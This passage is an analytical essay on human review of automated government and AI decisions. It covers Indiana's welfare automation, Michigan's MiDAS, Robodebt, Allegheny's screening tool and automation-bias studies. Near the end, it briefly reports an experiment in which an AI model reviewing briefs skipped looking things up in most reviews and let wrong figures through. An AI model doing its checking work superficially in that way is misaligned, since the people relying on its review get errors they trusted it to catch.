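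The assumption is fairly convincing, though. Food assistance enrolment in the two groups had moved almost in parallel for 18 years before the switch. Afterwards, the groups barely differed on Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle. Adding border counties in neighbouring states to the comparison gave similar results.

### What Indiana's counties lost

One year after the switch, the IBM counties had 15% fewer people on food assistance than expected from the comparison. They had 24% fewer on cash assistance and 4% fewer on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

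| Programme | How often recipients renew | Enrolment after one year | Enrolment after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash assistance | Every 6 months | 24% lower | No difference |
| Food assistance | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% lower | 3% lower, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4% lower | 2% lower |

The programmes that required more frequent renewals lost more people. Each renewal gave the system another chance to lose a document or miss a call. Families on cash assistance may also have been poorer and coped less well with paperwork, but the differences must come mainly from the programmes, because they also appeared among people who were receiving all three benefits before the switch. Wu and Meyer found that over three years, cash assistance enrolment in this group fell by 11.5% and food assistance by 4.2%, while Medicaid enrolment hardly changed.

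Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower four years after Indiana ended the contract. However, the statistical evidence for Medicaid is weaker than for the other two programmes. Counties that switched together may have shared other local changes, and when Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the Medicaid results were no longer statistically significant. The short-term falls in food and cash assistance were still significant, but only at a looser threshold.

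The system also turned away different people at application than at renewal. New food assistance recipients in the IBM counties had average past incomes 8.9% lower than expected from the comparison, so the applicants who gave up or failed were probably better off. But people who left food assistance also had incomes 7.9% lower than expected and 5.1% higher rates of disability, so at renewal the system tended to remove people who needed the help more.

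Wu and Meyer think the extra burden put off both the least needy, who were mostly new applicants, and the most needy, who were mostly already enrolled. Anyone who looked only at the average recipient would have missed this, because those who remained on food assistance were slightly poorer than before, which makes the system look well targeted.

Some of the people Indiana's system turned away were probably not entitled to benefits. The share of food assistance cases that received too much money fell sharply in the state after 2008, compared with the rest of the country. Those figures are statewide, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the IBM counties. But the system was meant in part to reduce fraud, and it may have partly succeeded while also cutting off eligible disabled people.

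### Was it the missing caseworkers?

Wu and Meyer measured the combined effect of everything that changed when a county switched, not only the loss of assigned caseworkers. About 1,500 of the state agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, where they still worked on benefits but took tasks from a computerised queue instead of looking after particular families. Applicants spoke to a different person each time they got through, and tens of thousands of calls went unanswered.

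IBM also wanted all records in electronic form, so people had to resubmit documents that the local office already held on paper. The backlog of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. One missing document could be enough for a denial. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the denial notices did not identify the mistake. Some call centre workers were so far behind that they recommended denials early to make their work look on time.

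A remote system with enough staff and a working scanner might have done much less harm, so removing caseworkers need not cause a 15% fall at every agency. Still, caseworkers had previously kept some people from losing their benefits because of these problems. In its later lawsuit against IBM, the state described a woman with terminal cancer who missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital. She phoned the call centre to explain, but still lost her Medicaid and then her food assistance. A caseworker who knew her would almost certainly have rescheduled the interview.

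Indiana formally kept the final decision in every case, but this did little to protect people whose documents had gone missing, because an official reading the file would have seen only that it was incomplete. After ending the contract, the state moved eligibility decisions back to local offices and gave people more chances to meet a caseworker in person, but kept some of the modernised system.

### Michigan's fraud findings

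In Indiana, people mostly lost benefits because of incomplete paperwork, but in Michigan, software accused people of fraud. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013, after a state auditor found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people over the next two years.

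The agency based some of these accusations on averaged wages. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, is then out of work, and claims benefits for the remaining weeks. Averaged over all 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week. The worker truthfully reports no wages while claiming benefits, but the averaged record appears to show $500 in each of those weeks. The agency treated such a mismatch as evidence that the person had worked while claiming benefits and hidden it.

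The software decided many of these cases alone (auto-adjudication). In 2016 the agency reviewed 22,427 of them and found that about 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. It then turned to roughly 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement. By May 2017, about halfway through this second review, it had checked 14,454 cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

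Staff involvement may not explain why the error rate was half as high in the cases staff handled, because those cases weren't assigned at random. The software may have decided the simplest mismatches alone and passed on the cases with more evidence of fraud, in which case accusations in the staff's cases would have been more likely to be correct from the start. The agency also reviewed only findings of fraud, so neither figure includes accusations that staff had rejected at the time.

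The two reversal rates are therefore consistent with staff catching almost any share of the wrong accusations. If 93 of every 100 accusations in both groups were wrong at the start, staff would have had to throw out about 87 of those 93 to bring the wrong share down to 47.5% without dropping a sound accusation. But if only 47.5% of the cases the software sent them were wrong, they could have caught none and produced the same result.

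In 72% of the overturned cases, the agency had averaged a quarter's wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed such averages as proof that somebody had worked in a particular week. Averaging was the agency's practice, not a mistake by individual employees. Someone checking the calculation would have found the software's arithmetic correct, and may not have had the authority to object to the method.

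In another 15%, the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something new. Those cases, about 1,000 in all, might have gone differently if someone had reached the claimants earlier. In 5%, or about 340 cases, there had been no overpayment, so there could be no fraud. A reviewer with access to the file should have caught those in a few minutes.

The review looks nominal, although the agency does not explain what "some level of staff involvement" meant, and it could have been anything from a full investigation to a click. Either way, a 47.5% reversal rate is terrible for accusations of fraud, but a reversal did not prove that the accused person was innocent. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which many employers were reluctant to do, so some real overpayments probably went unproven.

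The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and left these decisions to trained staff. Michigan later banned fraud findings without human verification. The ban would have helped most in cases that the software decided alone. It might have done little for claimants whose cases staff had already handled, if staff kept averaging wages.

For many people the corrections came too late. Carr describes claimants who lost their homes, had their wages seized or went bankrupt, including some who were still failing credit checks years later. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants, nearly nine years after the case began.

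### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia made the same kind of calculation on a much larger scale. In 2015, its Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink benefits service, began the scheme now known as Robodebt to recover overpayments going back to 2010. The software compared the income people had reported to Centrelink with what their employers had reported to the tax office.

Centrelink assessed income every fortnight, but the tax office mostly had annual totals. Robodebt used income averaging, which divided the total evenly over the employment period the employer had given, often the full 26 fortnights.

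Suppose that a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight only while out of work. Suppose also that the benefit shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. (The rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| In each of the 13 fortnights on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
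|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Income averaging produces a debt of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights for somebody who reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The method works only for people with steady earnings all year, who are less likely to need benefits. In *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, an expert who reported to the later inquiry wrote that income averaging suited students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

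Mr S, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office calls him, was a security guard whose shifts changed every fortnight. He said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He went online, saw that the total for his annual earnings was right and confirmed it, not realising that the system would then average it. Centrelink told him he owed A$3,777.43. After he asked for a reassessment and gave more details of his earnings, the debt fell to zero.

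### The checks that officials dropped

Before Robodebt, the department had about 300,000 mismatches a year and investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. The acting Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), describes the process. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips. If these did not settle it, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer and entered the actual fortnightly earnings into a calculator. The guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures.

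Under Robodebt, the government stopped asking employers about people's earnings and left people to prove their own, sometimes from more than five years earlier. The tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years, and some former employers had closed. If somebody did not reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the system averaged their income and sent a bill. Until early 2017, it could also add a 10% penalty automatically.

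Because the reviews now required so little work from officials, the department planned 783,000 of them in 2016–17, about 39 times as many as before. It could no longer concentrate on the most suspicious cases. By late 2016 it was starting 10,000 to 20,000 reviews a week, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, part of a Senate committee's report. Even at the old error rate, that many reviews would have produced far more wrong debts, and the error rate had almost certainly risen too.

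Removing the officers was only part of the problem, though, because Robodebt ran for a year before most of the software was ready. From July 2015, officers worked through 100,000 cases and calculated the debts by hand under the new rules. They no longer contacted employers, which had been the most important check, and they averaged a person's income if the person did not respond or gave incomplete information.

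Glenn points out that everyone who responded during that year spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation and judge it, whereas the later system sent people to a website. Even so, a pilot of the scheme had already indicated that about 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because of averaging. The royal commission that later investigated Robodebt called this result alarming, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

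Officers who remained after the software took over also had less power to correct it. A Centrelink employee warned in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people or their employers had already provided. When officers did reassess cases, they sometimes made mistakes. A woman whom Glenn calls Ms H had left a job in November 2010, but the system spread her income over the full year. She uploaded bank statements and a contract, and a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. A debt collector then demanded A$5,874.53, but the department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

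### A misleading comparison with the old system

In his 2017 report, Glenn was satisfied that the debts calculated under Robodebt were accurate, given the information the department had at the time. One reason was that the share of letter recipients who turned out to have no debt, about 20%, was roughly the same as under the old process. The Senate committee puts that share at 25.5% for the manual checks of 2009–10.

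Similar percentages do not mean that the two processes were equally accurate. Under the old process, an officer had usually tried to establish the actual earnings of people who ended up with a debt. Under Robodebt, the remaining 80% included people who had never seen the letter and people like Mr S, who had confirmed an annual total without understanding the consequences. The new system also examined cases that were less suspicious, so a larger share of people should have turned out to owe nothing.

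Glenn saw part of the danger. The department told him it had never modelled how many debts averaging would overstate or understate, and he recommended testing a sizeable sample. Comparing that sample with a sample of the old debts would have given the department a baseline.

In 2014, lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. It also found that another official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled officers of a second department in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for ministers. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including the former minister and later prime minister Scott Morrison. The Ombudsman was in effect another human reviewer, with more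 authority than any caseworker, but could not judge the scheme properly without the facts.

### What the Royal Commission found

The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke social security law. In November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

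In 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words the prime minister quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Albanese). The commission blamed pressure for savings, haste and officials' dishonesty as well as the automation. It knew of several people who had died by suicide after being told they owed money, and found that these deaths had not led either department to review the whole scheme.

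Removing caseworkers explains only part of the harm, because the scheme itself was unlawful. An officer who followed its rules would still have issued unlawful debts, as officers probably did in 2015–16. But under the old rules, an officer who telephoned an employer would often have discovered that a debt did not exist. Cutting those calls made the savings look so large because each review became cheap and many produced a debt that nobody had verified.

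The staff might have stopped the scheme earlier if managers had asked them. One employee told the public service union that the compliance team never had a chance to look at the online system before its launch and could have pointed out many problems. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult front-line staff when it designs new programmes, and that the government consider giving an independent body the power to audit automated decisions.

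Automated errors in Australian benefits continued after Robodebt. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports that a different system, which checks whether jobseekers meet their obligations, unlawfully cancelled 964 payments between April 2022 and July 2024. The Ombudsman attributed the cancellations to an IT error.

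## How often do human reviewers catch a machine's errors?

Michigan's staff and CNET's editors missed many errors, but neither case gives a catch rate. To measure one, researchers need to know which of a machine's outputs were wrong and what the reviewers did with each. A child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania accidentally produced both kinds of data.

### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

When somebody reports a neglected child in Allegheny County, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores most reports from 1 to 20 on how likely the child is to be reported again or placed outside the home. If the placement score is 18 or higher, the tool flags the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

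For the first two and a half years, a fault in the live database queries made some scores wrong. The queries returned zeros for facts that the county had on file, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low. The workers didn't know about the fault. The county later recalculated the scores with the correct data.

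De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score each worker saw with the corrected one. Suppose two families both show a score of 13, but one should have had 17. Workers who rely only on the score will treat them alike, while workers who notice something else about the second family will investigate it more often. Researchers could not ethically give child-protection workers false scores on purpose, but the fault allowed them to test this on real cases.

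Workers did well when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. These decisions seem to have been justified, since more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other families investigated.

Workers did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all the families that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They therefore rejected 43% of the mistaken flags, only nine percentage points above their 34% rejection rate for all flags.

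In a longer paper with nearly the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the decisions, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The result for low scores held up. The result for mistaken flags looked worse, because workers seemed to investigate those families more often than similar families without a flag. That would be automation bias, but the data included only 41 such cases, too few to be sure.

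The fault also depended partly on the family's circumstances, so the families with wrongly low scores may have been riskier in ways that a worker could hear on the phone. Some apparent resistance to wrong scores may just be good judgement about worrying calls.

### What the workers knew that the tool didn't

Call workers had information besides the score. They had spoken to the person making the report, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history still appeared correctly. The tool displayed a number without the data behind it, so nobody could see the false zeros. But a worker who had read the file already had an opinion about the family, and sometimes the score didn't match it.

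This explains how the workers could compensate for a fault they didn't know about. They made better decisions about individual families, but the tool kept producing wrong scores until February 2019.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 11 senior workers, who had learned the job before the tool arrived and so might be expected to catch more of its errors, with 16 who started later and 49 temporary workers. The junior workers followed the scores slightly more closely. An extra point on the scale raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for them and 0.8 for the seniors.

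However, experience made no measurable difference to correcting the fault. In cases without a mandatory flag, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate when a score was too low than when it was right. All of them could open the same files, and this apparently mattered more than experience. All three groups also had trouble with scores that were too high.

### Were the workers fairer than the tool?

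Allegheny's workers also reduced the racial gap in investigations by departing from the tool. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, calculated that relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children. The workers, who could see the tool's scores, investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of about 7 percentage points instead of 18.

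Part of the difference arises because the tool would have sent many more children in both groups for investigation. Fogliato and colleagues removed this effect by holding the total number of investigations constant. The tool would then have sent 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases for investigation, while the workers sent 62% and 53%. The tool's gap was still larger, at 15 percentage points compared with the workers' 9.

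The researchers then visited the hotline and asked the workers how they had reduced racial disparities. According to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, most had not been trying to. They thought the tool scored families too high for having a lot of past contact with public services, which was more common among Black families. One worker said that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with what was happening in the family today.

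The workers' racial gap was smaller, but Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the workers or the tool alone made more accurate decisions. In the first version of the analysis, the tool was right about 51.0% of children and the workers about 46.5%. After the county supplied better data, the workers were right more often, at 50.4% to the tool's 48.4%. The workers' racial gap had also been about 8 points before the tool existed, so they may have been deciding cases much as they had before.

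### Reviewers who ignore the machine

A reviewer who ignores a machine avoids all of its errors but loses its good advice. Teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, came close to doing this when they decided which reports to investigate. In some randomly chosen meetings, they could see a risk score, but only after discussing the case.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which child welfare teams discussed 207 reports, spending about 12 minutes on each. The risk score changed a team's decision only twice. In one of those cases, a team had decided not to investigate some cuts on a child, then saw a score of 16 and admitted that it could not rule out abuse.

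When a score matched their own judgment, caseworkers took it as confirmation and moved on. They found mid-scale scores useless, and they usually looked for reasons to think a score was wrong if it differed from their judgment. In a case of suspected neglect, one caseworker dismissed a score of 19, partly because nothing in the report suggested that the child was malnourished.

Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound. The tool used only historical data, so its scores didn't reflect the new report or a recent divorce. But the caseworkers had learned little about how the scores worked, and they never questioned a score that matched their own judgment. Nobody established which of the disputed scores were right, so we don't know whether the caseworkers were catching errors or dismissing good warnings.

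Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a more encouraging result from a randomised trial of a similar tool in another Colorado county. In a sample of 4,681, children whose cases went to teams with access to the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. These teams made better choices about which families to investigate, without investigating more of them. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score let them spend less time searching old records and concentrate on what had changed in the family.

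The teams did not follow the scores mechanically. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool would probably have done worse alone than the teams did with it. They could only estimate this, because the law and practical difficulties ruled out letting the tool decide cases alone.

### When experts accept a wrong answer

Radiologists in the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites had only the image, their own skill and the AI's suggestion, whereas child-protection workers had information that their tools lacked. The AI's first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A review article, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

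| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped here, unlike in Allegheny, perhaps because the radiologists had no file to consult. But even the most experienced were wrong in more than half of the cases with a bad suggestion. The experiment predates today's AI and used invented suggestions, so it measures trust in a machine, not the accuracy of any real product.

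Language models can mislead doctors too. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases, with optional help from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of ChatGPT's six answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors chose the correct diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for doctors who got sound advice.

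The 76.1% includes the three cases where the advice was sound. If the doctors did as well on those as the other group, they must have been right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, which is almost 30 points lower.

Even this may overstate how well the doctors caught errors. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and a doctor who never looked at the wrong answer could not have been misled by it. The model, GPT-4o, is far behind current ones, but this matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors.

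Medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were harder to mislead. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They followed the AI across an important 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in 38.

Those 38 cases are about 7% of all 560 assessments. That total includes assessments in which the AI was right, so the experts must have been misled more than 7% of the time when it was wrong. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Having to give their own answer first may have protected these experts, although the experiment did not test this separately.

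Reviewers can check a mark less effectively when they are told it came from an AI, even if the mark is the same. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a pupil's work with a deliberately wrong mark and said it came from either an AI or a person. They measured how far each teacher's revised mark remained from the fair one. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers in Greece took part. In one version, the pupil had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, but the suggested mark was 5.

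After teachers reviewed a mark that was too harsh, the remaining shortfall was 22% larger if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given the mark, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the mark was too generous, it made no significant difference whether they thought an AI or a colleague had given it.

Polished writing can also hide errors. The software company Atlassian asked people to review a proposal with two flaws. When an AI had polished the text, reviewers were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw and 15% less likely to flag the second, even though they spent 62% more time reviewing it.

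These experiments may exaggerate the problem in ordinary work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who try to finish as many tasks as possible and have no stake in the answers. All four that found no bias tested specialists on tasks from their own work. Three other studies that tested specialists this way did find bias, but the evidence was much weaker.

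A trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also found no sign that doctors were copying an AI's assessments. Their notes were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who had not used the chatbot. But comparing notes does not show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors using it would have caught.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

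In another respect, the experiments probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan faced planted errors in half of their cases, and the radiologists in 12 of 40. A good AI system makes far fewer mistakes, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and expect the answer to be no.

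Trained professionals have the same problem. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found that radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in a set of mammograms where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% when the researchers slipped the same mammograms into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. Checking a news article or a benefit decision is a different task, so the exact numbers may not apply, but an editor who has approved 200 sound articles in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

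The catch rate therefore tends to fall as the software improves. In an invented example, better software cuts errors from 200 to 20, but the reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to 40%. The reviewer then misses 12 errors instead of 60, so the public is still much better off. But an organization that assumed its reviewer still caught 70% would expect only 6 missed errors, half the real number.

Expecting few errors could be enough to make a reviewer careless. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment on this in which the reviewer was an AI model, not a person. The researcher told the model that 3% of the material was wrong, when the true rate was 30%, and it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the model knew the true rate.

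### Does adding a person improve the result?

Reviewers also overrule correct answers, so a catch rate alone doesn't show whether review is worthwhile. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the human or the AI.

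People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse at it overrule the AI when it is right. Grimon and Mills think their result fits this pattern, because the child-protection teams had information that the tool lacked.

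*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial of 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors with access could have improved a lot by trusting it more.

The experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's much stronger models. AI probably now outperforms human reviewers on more tasks, and on those tasks a reviewer is more likely to lower average performance. But a reviewer who sometimes makes good answers worse could still be worth employing if they reliably stop the most harmful errors.

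Newer research on radiologists helps explain why combinations of humans and AI often disappoint. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but background information unavailable to the AI did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew, which ignores the risk of correlated errors.

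### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many governments nevertheless rely on a person to keep their algorithms safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, overrule its good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart.

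Green's second objection is that the policies make matters worse by giving false reassurance. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it. The public could then review the case.

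The Allegheny County case partly answers the first objection, since workers there did compensate for many wrong scores. But nobody could have predicted this just from the rule that a worker makes the decision. Michigan also had staff involved in thousands of fraud cases, with much worse results. So even someone more optimistic about reviewers than Green would find it hard to dispute his demand for evidence in advance.

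### Edited newspapers also make many errors

Reviewers miss many errors even when no machine is involved. In 2005, when American newspapers had much larger copy desks than they do now, Scott Maier published *Accuracy Matters*, a survey of 4,800 people who had been sources for stories in 14 newspapers. They found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories.

Maier's figure and CNET's correction of 53% of its AI articles aren't really comparable, though Maier's makes CNET's look less extraordinary. Maier asked people about stories in which they appeared, and they could object to emphasis as well as facts, whereas CNET audited its own explainers. Neither the survey nor the audit gives a catch rate, but Maier's survey makes it unreasonable to assume that an editor's careful reading would have left an article free of errors.

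### What helps reviewers catch errors

The strongest evidence is that independent information helps reviewers catch errors. Expertise is a poor substitute. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who studies AI in healthcare, used an AI tool to polish a research paper and did not notice that it had inserted an invented source. The journal asked about the source before publication, according to Fortune (2026). Trying to find the source would have revealed the problem more reliably than any amount of rereading.

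The information also has to be easy to get. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to check. An Allegheny worker could open a family's file during the call, but a CNET editor would have had to research the article again.

Time matters mainly because it lets reviewers use that information. Allegheny's workers spent about half an hour on a call and the report about it. A reviewer with 20 seconds might never have opened the same files, even with access to them. But rereading a polished text for longer may help little, as Atlassian's reviewers found.

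The effect of reviewers' authority to overrule the tool is harder to judge, because no experiment here varied it alone. The workers in Grimon and Mills' trial could ignore the tool completely and did well. In Allegheny, workers had more trouble with mistaken flags, which they could reject only with a supervisor's approval. Needing approval may have discouraged them, but high scores were also harder to correct when no approval was required.

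Experience seems to help most when reviewers have little other information, as with the mammograms. It may also be hard to preserve. Some of Allegheny's workers had learned to read the records before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later will do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova found no difference between newer and older workers in correcting the fault, but the newer workers were still working alongside the older ones.

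Feedback plausibly helps reviewers catch errors, but this claim has the least direct evidence. Caseworkers in Douglas County kept explaining away scores without finding out whether they were right, so they had little chance to improve. Allegheny's workers didn't know that their disagreements with the tool had a common cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. But the workers might also have trusted that display and stopped opening the files, which had protected them from the tool's errors.

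## Which functions are lost with the reviewers?

The experiments on catch rates treat a reviewer as somebody who accepts or rejects an item. Real reviewers also phoned employers, slowed down the queue, and labelled the samples companies use to calculate their error rates. An organization that automates only the decision to accept or reject loses these other functions.

Reviewers performed eight functions in the cases so far. Most of those cases are failures, which show reviewers' contributions more clearly than their mistakes. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise on accidents in medicine and other hazardous work, Richard Cook warns that knowing how an accident ended makes its warning signs look more obvious than they were. Checks that would have prevented a failure also look obvious in hindsight.

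### Judging a single item

The most familiar function is checking output against common sense and context. A reviewer can compare an item with everything they know, not only with the data the software used. They know, for example, that a food bank is not a tourist attraction, but no specification could list every such fact. Experts often can't write down their own checks either. Van Voorst (2025), in *What do you mean we use intuition*, found that diagnostic intuition plays an important part in the daily work of healthcare professionals. Such intuition is hard to automate, whether or not it is accurate.

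The best numerical evidence is that the success rate of appeals to YouTube doubled in 2020, though partly because YouTube had decided to accept lower accuracy. MSN's garbled articles also suggest that nobody was making this check, but CNET's errors got past editors who were supposed to make it.

Sometimes the right decision is not to process an item at all. Making that decision is a separate function from catching errors, because the output may have nothing wrong with it. MSN's poll about a young woman's death was on topic and presumably worked as intended, so a check for technical faults would have passed it. Preventing it required someone to decide beforehand that an article like that should have no poll. MSN's editors may never have had this task, so Facebook's Trending editors, who could reject an article outright, are a slightly better example.

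Reviewers can also seek information the system lacks. Robodebt's software could not work out fortnightly earnings from an annual total, but an officer could get them by phoning the employer. The strongest evidence is from Allegheny County, where workers who could open a family's file often compensated for a score that was too low.

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who writes about automated welfare systems, describes cases from Indiana. The state's remote system denied benefits to a deaf woman who could not complete a telephone interview. It also closed the case of a nun who was playing the church organ on the day of her interview and had repeatedly tried to reschedule. A caseworker could have resolved either problem with one question. Eubanks opposes this kind of automation and chose striking examples, so they can't show how common such denials were.

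### Noticing a pattern and stopping it

A reviewer who handles many similar cases may notice that the errors share a cause. In a hypothetical example, a caseworker normally rejects about three of every 100 fraud findings the software makes, but one week rejects twelve of 100. Chance alone would produce a week that bad less than once in 10,000 weeks, so something in the system has probably changed. The caseworker then needs to reach somebody who can stop the software.

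Reviewers have a poor record of recognising when many errors share one cause. Allegheny's workers did not realise that a single fault lay behind the wrong scores. Their corrections may even have helped to hide it, because fewer wrong scores led to decisions that looked wrong.

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described a similar effect in industrial plants. An automatic controller can keep compensating for a failing part, so operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. The errors in Allegheny's tool were hard to see because a score calculated from false zeros looked like any other score.

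In Australia, staff noticed that the errors had a common cause, but the government kept raising debts based on averaged income for almost three years after a Centrelink employee warned about it in January 2017. Reviewers who notice a common cause can do little about it if they don't have the power to stop the process.

### Who measures the system?

Companies also use reviewers' judgments to train and measure their software. Meta estimates the prevalence of a type of content, meaning its share of everything people view, by having reviewers label a sample of views, so the estimate depends on how they label it.

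At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to the change in reviewers' training and workflows. If the new labels are more accurate, Meta's previous report understated the prevalence by about a third, going by the midpoints of the two ranges.

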